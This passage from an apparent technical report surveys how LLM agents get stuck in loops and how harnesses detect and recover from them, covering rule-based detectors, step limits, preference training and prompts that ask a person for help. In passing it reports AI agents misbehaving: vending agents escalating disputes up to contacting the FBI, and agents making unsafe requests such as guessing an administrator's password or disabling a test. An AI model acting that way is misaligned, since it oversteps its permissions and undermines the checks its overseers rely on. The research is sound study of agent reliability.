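The other two results depend on details of the tools. If the agent both edits and tests through a single shell tool, every edit resets OpenRouter's count, so there is no alarm. The Rust rule appears to compare only which tools alternate, so it would also stop an agent that had made four successful changes and tested each one.

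### Rules with a model's confirmation

*CANDID*, the system for desktop agents, combines rules with a model's judgement. Before each action, its rules compare the proposed action with the last five. They flag a third action of the same type in the same region of the screen, a third scroll or wait, or a third entry of the same text or keys. The rules use regions because two clicks on the same button can have slightly different coordinates. Another rule looks back eight actions and flags repeated cycles of two to four actions.

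If the date-parser agent worked on a desktop and typed each fix and each test command as a single action, the rules would flag the test at steps 5, 7 and 9. The cycle rule would also match at step 9, because the four-step cycle would have occurred twice.

CANDID intervenes on a flag only after prompting the model that runs the agent to judge whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. The model gets the task, the recent actions and the current screenshot, but not the rule's evidence, which might bias its answer. The correct answer would be no for the test at step 5 and yes at step 7. But the model judging the action is the same one that is stuck, and if it still treats the test as running the edited file, it may count every new edit as progress.

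If the model confirms the loop, CANDID samples four alternative actions and excludes those that match the repeated pattern. The evaluation used 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with five runs per setting. With a 50-step limit, the success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and from 32.8% to 34.8% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger model also had a safeguard against declaring a task finished too early, so only the smaller model's gain of two percentage points measures the effect of the loop module alone. That gain was about the same with a 100-step limit.

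For the larger model, the two modules together increased input tokens by 19% and running time by 10%. The loop module intervened on 27% of all steps, which is plausible for a model that repeated its previous action on about 30% of steps. Loop checks can trigger much less often, as in *RADAgent* (2026), where an agent runs genetic analyses with an open model. Its loop check triggered 14 times in 6 sessions and never on the simple deterministic steps.

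The repeat threshold matters more than the other settings. When CANDID's rules flagged a loop after two repeats instead of three, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell to 33.0%, almost the same as with no detector. The paper suggests that the more sensitive rule interrupted legitimate repetition, even though the model's confirmation was meant to prevent this. Requiring clicks to hit exactly the same point did no harm, so matching screen positions more loosely had no clear benefit.

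A correct alarm may still come too late for the agent to complete the task. The agent completed only 34 (18%) of the 192 analyzed tasks in which the loop module intervened. According to the paper, loops tend to occur on hard tasks, so this low rate does not show that the alarms were wrong.

### What exact matching misses

If the date-parser agent goes on to try fixes C, D and E, a detector that matches calls can catch the loop only from the repeated test command. If the agent varies that command too, as in the sympy run, the detector misses the loop.

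OpenRouter says its detector cannot catch some loops, including those with changing inputs or rephrased text. Developers can partly fix this by choosing which inputs to compare. If they compared only the name of the edited file, fixes A to E would all match, but so would five careful changes to one long file.

The harness can also make a repeated call look new. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes harnesses that save space by answering a second read of an unchanged file with a short note that it is unchanged. The note differs from the original result, so a detector that compares results starts counting one call late unless it treats the note as a repeat.

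Exact matching works worst on spirals. Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed the same supplier every day, but the wording, the deadline and the amount it demanded kept changing. Counting emails to one recipient would have caught this, but it would also flag a shop that orders from the same supplier every week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated from executives to the FBI, so even the recipient changed.

OpenHands' rule for consecutive messages might miss a loop like o3-mini's, in which the model spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls in ordinary text. The vending harness answered each message with a reminder. If the reminder counts as a user message, the detector's count restarts each time and never reaches three.

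### Measuring progress

A detector can instead look for a lack of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests an alarm when the agent's state has not changed for a set number of steps. In the date-parser run, the detector would need to track the test result, which the user asked the agent to change and which never changes. The source file changes with every edit, so a detector that tracks files would count each edit as progress.

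A harness for coding agents could therefore record which tests fail and with what error, and raise an alarm after three runs with the same failures. This rule would trigger just after the test at step 5. It would also catch fixes C, D and E, but would not flag an agent that was using its failures to narrow down the fault. It would raise false alarms on repairs that need several edits before any test result can change, and it would miss an agent that stops running tests.

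The Rust component includes a simpler progress rule, which looks for five calls to one tool that have different arguments but return identical results. It would correctly match five searches that find nothing, but it would also match five successful edits if the editing tool returns the same confirmation message for each.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a coding harness that uses fixed rules, with no extra model calls, to detect repeated failures and rereading without an edit. In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, a rule triggered when the agent reissued a call after seven turns without having changed any source code. Lewis warns that such a rule can interrupt useful repetition. Shu and colleagues analysed completed runs and found that two-thirds of those matching their search-loop rule went on to succeed, which suggests that a live alarm based on that rule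 would mostly interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

Lewis tested the detector only as part of a package that also shortened old tool results as the context filled up. With a context of 20,480 tokens, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With 262,144 tokens, where space was no longer a constraint, the agent solved 101 tasks with the package and 102 without it. The gain therefore probably came mostly from the space freed by shortening tool results, but confirming this would require testing the detector alone.

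Another model could also read the run at intervals and judge whether the agent was making progress. Joshi describes this option as covering more cases but being less predictable. Such a judge could detect that a one-second deadline is absurd, which counting repeated calls would not reveal. If it cost as much per token as the agent and read the same context at every step, it would roughly double the input cost. Running it every twentieth step would add only about 5%, but it might then detect a spiral up to 19 steps late. It could also mistake persistence for a loop, since telling them apart requires judging whether the latest failure ruled anything out.

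### Polling

Waiting for a slow process causes false alarms in almost any detector that counts repeats. In the earlier ten-minute build example, OpenDev would skip the third status check, and OpenHands would raise an alarm at the fourth if the agent's thoughts were also identical. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* would send a reminder at the fifth check but let the agent continue, because it ends a run only when the repeated calls fail.

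OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool from loop detection if they know that repeated calls to it are harmless. A cleaner solution is to make polling unnecessary. Joshi describes harnesses that move a slow command to the background and notify the agent when it finishes, though the harness still needs a deadline in case the command hangs.

### Step limits and unbounded code

Most harnesses also have a step limit, which is about 100 in Joshi's. The limit eventually stops every loop, including those that no detector recognizes, but it would also stop an agent that is one step away from solving a hard bug.

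The steps that a loop wastes before the limit are expensive because the model rereads its growing history at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens and nothing shortens the context, the model reads about 27,500 tokens of history over 10 steps and 2.5 million over 100, which is about 92 times as much. Reusing earlier processing lowers the price of this rereading.

Lowering the step limit barely reduces an agent's success rate if the agent rarely benefits from the extra steps. Without CANDID's modules, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps increased Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate only from 35.3% to 35.4%. Stronger agents can work productively for much longer, so the same limit could stop them on many tasks they would otherwise complete.

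The limit also has to cover every path by which the program can continue. Joshi describes a bug in which one such path skips the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit. Nested retry limits can multiply. In Joshi's own harness, the code that contacts the model provider could try three times in each of six rounds, for up to 18 attempts.

Some programs have no effective limit. This is a fault in the code rather than in the model's judgement, and developers can look for it before the agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program that checks for this fault in Python projects built with any of eight common agent frameworks. It maps how model calls, tool calls and retries can lead back to one another, and looks for cycles that can repeat a costly operation or keep adding to the agent's history. It then checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that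 depends on the model's output does not count, because the model may never produce that output. A limit on one agent's turns does not count either if an outer cycle can restart that agent forever.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. It reported 74 possible faults, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the reviewers found a limit that IAL-Scan had missed. Fourteen of the confirmed faults were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, the same kind of exchange that kept Claudius and Seymour Cash writing through the night. Another confirmed fault was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the code added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on retries.

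Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked extra warnings from two other methods based on language models, they found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. A confirmed fault means only that the code allows endless repetition, not that anyone saw an agent run forever.

IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops that depend on the meaning of the agent's actions. If the harness had a working step limit, the date-parser agent would pass IAL-Scan's check but could still spend every permitted step on fixes A and B.

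## Getting an agent out of a loop

To recover from a loop, an agent has to stop repeating itself and regain a correct view of its situation. A step limit would end the date-parser run, but the function would still return 4 March. Quitting the task doesn't count as recovery, and neither does switching to another useless action, such as a third way of swapping day and month.

Researchers usually use a slightly weaker standard for recovery. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, counts a recovery if the agent drops the misbehavior and makes clear progress in the next 15 steps. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) also requires the progress to be based on what the agent has observed. Claudius might have met *Wink*'s standard after its identity episode, even though it explained the episode with an April Fool's story.

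Agents sometimes escape a loop without help, mostly on easy tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On hard tasks, the best model recovered from 12% of its loops, and most recovered from almost none.

### Remedies compared on one model

Chen and colleagues tried many remedies under the same conditions. They used Qwen3-8B on the 300 CodeGym tasks described earlier, with the 4,096-token limit.

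| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse exact duplicates of earlier calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Ask the model to reflect when it is stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Remind the model when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when the model is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Make the choice of words more random | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
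| Penalize loops in reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Train on preferences from the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

When the agent repeats a call, the duplicate blocker returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. The 46.7% includes these refused calls. If we count only calls that ran, 5.7% of runs contained a loop. But in 71.3% of tasks the agent proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Blocking saved no tokens, because the model has to write out every call before the harness can refuse it. The agent also solved no more tasks with the blocker than without it.

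Blocking a repeated action makes sense when repeating it does damage, as with a second payment. In the date-parser run, however, blocking would prevent the test from rerunning at step 3 and return the old failure, so the agent could never learn whether any fix had worked.

The table also shows that looping and success are only loosely related. More random wording produced more loops and, if anything, more solved tasks, though this comes from a single run.

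### Training on the agent's own loops

The most effective method against loops, which gives *DeLoop* its name, builds its training data from the agent's logs:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and flag each looping action with the exact-repeat rule.
2. Take the history just before that action as the prompt.
3. Use the looping action as the rejected response.
4. Use the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call as the preferred response. If there isn't one, discard the case.

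Nobody has to label anything or know the right answer to the task. About 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

One pair comes from the server-counting run described earlier. The prompt is the history up to a repeated search from row 3, column 0. The rejected response is that search, and the preferred response is the call the agent eventually made to mark the server at that position as visited.

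The training uses direct preference optimization, the same method that calmed Gemma. For a history x, a preferred action y⁺ and a rejected action y⁻, it minimizes

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The two models start out identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are initially zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

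In the training logs, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. For a pair with exactly these values, the bracket equals −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying by β gives about 4.2, and the loss drops to about 0.014. Both actions became less likely, but the looping one much more so, which means the model mainly learned what to avoid. The choice of preferred action still matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random action from the same history, loops remained in 41.9% of runs.

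At this model size, training reduces looping partly by making the agent submit its final answer sooner. Chen and colleagues froze 250 histories just before a loop and let the model choose the next action. Training reduced the share of repeated actions from 15.6% to 6.0%. It did not make the model more likely to choose the recorded loop-breaking call, but it raised the share of cases in which the model submitted a final answer from 3.6% to 24.0%. Answering early is often a sensible way to save effort. On 164 tasks, the trained and untrained agents both solved 30.1%, but the trained agent answered within four steps on average, while the untrained agent took 13.0.

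A low loop rate is a poor goal by itself. With a higher learning rate, the agent looped in 0.7% of runs, but it stopped after an average of 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove that if each action after the first compaction has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that averages no more than ε repeats per task can average at most ε/δ actions after that compaction. If δ is 0.25 and ε is 0.5, the limit is an average of two actions. To loop less and still do long tasks, an agent has to get better at telling repeats from new actions.

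The trained agent did improve in that respect. At steps 5 to 9, the share of actions that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, so shorter runs can't account for the whole effect. It also became less likely to make reasonable retries. When the same call had already returned different results, it retried in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%.

Larger models gained more. After training on their own loops, Qwen3-14B went from 45.1% to 52.3% of tasks solved and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, while their loop rates fell to about 12% and 13%. These gains recovered most of the performance the two models had lost to compaction. The drop in looping alone did not produce the gains. When Qwen3-14B trained on the smaller model's pairs, it looped in only 9.3% of runs but solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly below its original 45.1%.

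Results in other environments were mixed. The next table compares the untrained Qwen3-8B with a version also trained on loops from household and terminal tasks. On CodeGym, the trained version looped in 10.1% of runs and solved 30.3% of tasks.

| Environment | Loops before | Loops after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
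| Open-AgentRL (household tasks in another harness) | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The method could choose bad pairs in software repair. In the date-parser run, the test at step 3 repeats step 1 exactly, so it becomes the rejected action, and fix B becomes the preferred one. Training on this pair teaches the agent to write another fix without testing the last one. Step 5 yields a similar pair, with a return to fix A as the preferred action. If the agent printed the location of the imported file at step 10, steps 7, 8 and 9 would each yield a good pair with that check as the preferred action. Comparing the state of the files as well would avoid the two bad pairs.

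### Prompts that interrupt the agent

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can interrupt it. At Meta, a second model reads the run at fixed intervals and inserts advice when it detects a problem. Nanda and colleagues found loops in about 5% of 42,920 runs. In 963 conversations, the agent needed one intervention for a reasoning problem, a category that includes loops. A judging model counted 94% of those conversations as recovered.

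That figure has no comparison group, and some of those agents would have recovered anyway. At 200 moments when their system had detected a failure of progress or reasoning, Ji and colleagues ran two copies of the agent from the same state and intervened in only one. The agent recovered in 33.5% of cases without the intervention and 60.5% with it. The final score was higher with the intervention in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

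An interruption can help, although asking Qwen3-8B to reflect did little in CodeGym. The content of the prompt may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues give the agent a diagnosis, the evidence for it and lessons from earlier recoveries from the same kind of failure. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests used different models, tasks and measures.

Prompts work best when the agent already has the evidence it needs but isn't using it. They are less effective in large codebases, where agents recovered from only 34.0% of the stalls and repetitions that Ji and colleagues detected. Unnecessary prompts also hurt performance. In a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.170 without interventions but 0.136 when it received them without a check on whether it needed them.

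Bui found that when some reminders appeared at every step, the agent began to loop on the reminders themselves. OpenDev now allows up to three recovery prompts per error, after which the agent moves on or asks the user.

### Clearer tool messages

Some loops begin because an error message doesn't identify the kind of error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors into those that are temporary and call for a retry, those that need a corrected call, and those the agent can't fix. Their software adds a sentence suited to the kind of error. For errors the agent can't fix, it tells the model that neither retrying nor changing the arguments will help and that it should inform the user.

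On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, success on explicit errors rose when this guidance was delivered in a new message after the error. The gain was 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Bui similarly reports that specific advice for six types of error worked substantially better than a general instruction to try again.

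The guidance can also correct the opposite problem, failing to retry when a retry is the right response. Without it, five of the six models that Woo and colleagues tested at 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases.

Clearer messages can't help if the tool reports no error. They produced no measurable gain on a second benchmark of 24 tasks, which includes silently corrupted data. The software can also misjudge an error, which is risky when a retry could repeat a payment. Failed software tests are ambiguous because the right response depends on the cause. Woo and colleagues add no guidance in such cases, so the date-parser agent would get no help.

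The vending agents might have benefited more. If the sub-agent had added to its error message that no delivery had arrived yet and one was due later that day, the agents would have had less reason to suspect fraud.

### Checking the state

A state check is an action that tests a belief before the agent relies on it. It is the most direct remedy for loops and spirals that start when an agent misreads the state, as in the date-parser run and Claude 3.5 Haiku's dispute with its supplier.

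*ModuleGuard* (2024), a study of conflicts between Python packages, explains why a test can load a different file from the one the agent edited. The installation tool pip puts packages in the site-packages folder by default. When a program imports a module, Python searches for the name and stops at the first match, which may be the installed copy.

*BeyondSWE* (2026) describes a comparable mistake in a project that depended on old versions of the web framework Django. The agent assumed a much newer version, searched for evidence on that basis, and applied a modern coding pattern that didn't fit the installed version. If it had looked up the version number first, it would have known which documentation to trust.

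A badly run check can mislead the agent. For example, a Python command started from the source folder may import the local copy even though the test imports the installed one, which would falsely confirm the agent's belief. The date-parser agent should therefore print the file's location from inside the test.

A check can also come too early. Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. The agent also has to realize which belief it should check. A harness can help by requiring a check before certain actions, such as accusing a supplier, but only if its developers anticipated the mistake.

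### A fresh start or a stronger model

Restarting the agent with a short factual summary suits loops sustained by its context, such as those where it copies its own failed repairs or despairing remarks. As described earlier, fresh starts helped on short programming problems. They fail when the summary repeats the false belief behind the loop or when the new agent inherits faulty files without a warning.

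*CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a form of restart with two alternatives after the small model GPT-5.4 nano had failed a programming problem. In the restart, nano wrote a new program from a different plan. In the alternatives, either nano repaired its program using the error message, or the harness passed the problem and the error to the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Response to each failure | Problems solved | Average cost |
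|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 27.5% | $0.0012 |
| Start again from a new plan | 45.3% | $0.0016 |
| Use the stronger model | 68.6% | $0.0072 |
| Let a trained model choose | 81.7% | $0.0055 |

Starting again worked much better than attempting another repair and cost nearly the same. Among the strategies that respond to every failure in the same way, switching to the stronger model did best, but using it for every failure was wasteful. In the held-out data, 28% of failures were resolved only by further attempts with the small model, 45% only by the stronger model, and 27% by either.

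Those three groups add up to 100%, so the data contain only failures that at least one response could solve. The first attempt failed on about half of the original 27,300 problems, and no response solved roughly 30% of all problems. About two in five failures were therefore recoverable, so the stronger model would solve roughly 27% of all failures, not 68.6%. He et al. also model only one decision after one failure, whereas an agent in a fix loop has failed several times.

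Handing the task to a stronger model suits loops caused by a lack of ability. It is less certain to help when the cause is a false belief, because the stronger model may accept the previous agent's account of the problem.

### Early exit

Stopping early limits the damage and leaves part of the budget for something else, although it isn't recovery. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of early stopping with older open models. In one, the agent's instructions allowed it to exit. In the other, after every step, the same model answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether to stop.

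The separate question worked well for Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, where it shortened the average run from 33.4 steps to 9.6 and the success rate fell only from 23.1% to 20.9%. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, it shortened the average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6, but the success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.1%, so it stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

Lu and colleagues also let a stronger model take over after a weaker one had exited. Within the same 40 steps, this improved the weaker model's success rate by more than 10% and lost only two tasks that the weaker model would have solved alone. The stronger model solved 76.1% of these tasks by itself, so the main benefit of a handover is not having to run the expensive model on every task.

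A timely exit from a spiral may have benefits beyond the steps it saves, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was running a vending business it had no way to close.

### Asking a person

Agents are poor at recognizing in practice that some obstacles require a person. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs in deliberately broken environments, such as one where the agent had no permission to change a source folder. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents had collected enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% used up their 80-step budget.

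The researchers then added a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%. Unsafe requests, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so a visible way to ask for help seems to matter beyond giving them an honest way to stop.

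Agents can also ask for help too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent handed over an empty patch although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Other models rarely ask for help. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, did so in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. In a separate test on 102 new tasks, the harness reminded this model to review its options when the evidence matched a known pattern. The share of blocked runs in which it asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each accepted request, and the share of blocked tasks the agent then repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. These repairs meet the stricter definition of recovery because the agent identified the obstacle and then finished the work.

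A request for help also has to be useful to the person who receives it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, nearly all requests named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or tested. Even a good request can fail if the response is inadequate. The robot in Butter-Bench asked for the right help and was told only to redock. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several agents send questions to one person, a question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that needs the person's answer.

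### Which remedy reveals the installed copy?

In the date-parser run, only the state check reveals the installed copy directly. Several other remedies could lead the agent to make that check.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the date-parser run |
|---|---|
| Refuse duplicate calls | Prevents the agent from testing its fixes |
| Train on the agent's loops | Could teach it to check the import or to skip useful tests |
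| Ask it to reflect | Helps if it asks why two different fixes gave the same date |
| Add guidance to the error | Adds nothing, because a failed test is ambiguous |
| Print the file's location from inside the test | Reveals the installed copy |
| Restart with the good summary given earlier | Leads to the check, which the summary proposes |
| Use a stronger model | Helps if it questions which file the test imports |
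| Exit early | Saves steps but leaves the fault in place |
| Ask the user | Helps if the user knows how the package is installed |

Checking which file the test is running takes one command, so it should come before a restart, a stronger model or a question to the user. A harness that detects three identical test failures could prompt the agent to run this check, as well as warning it that it is stuck.
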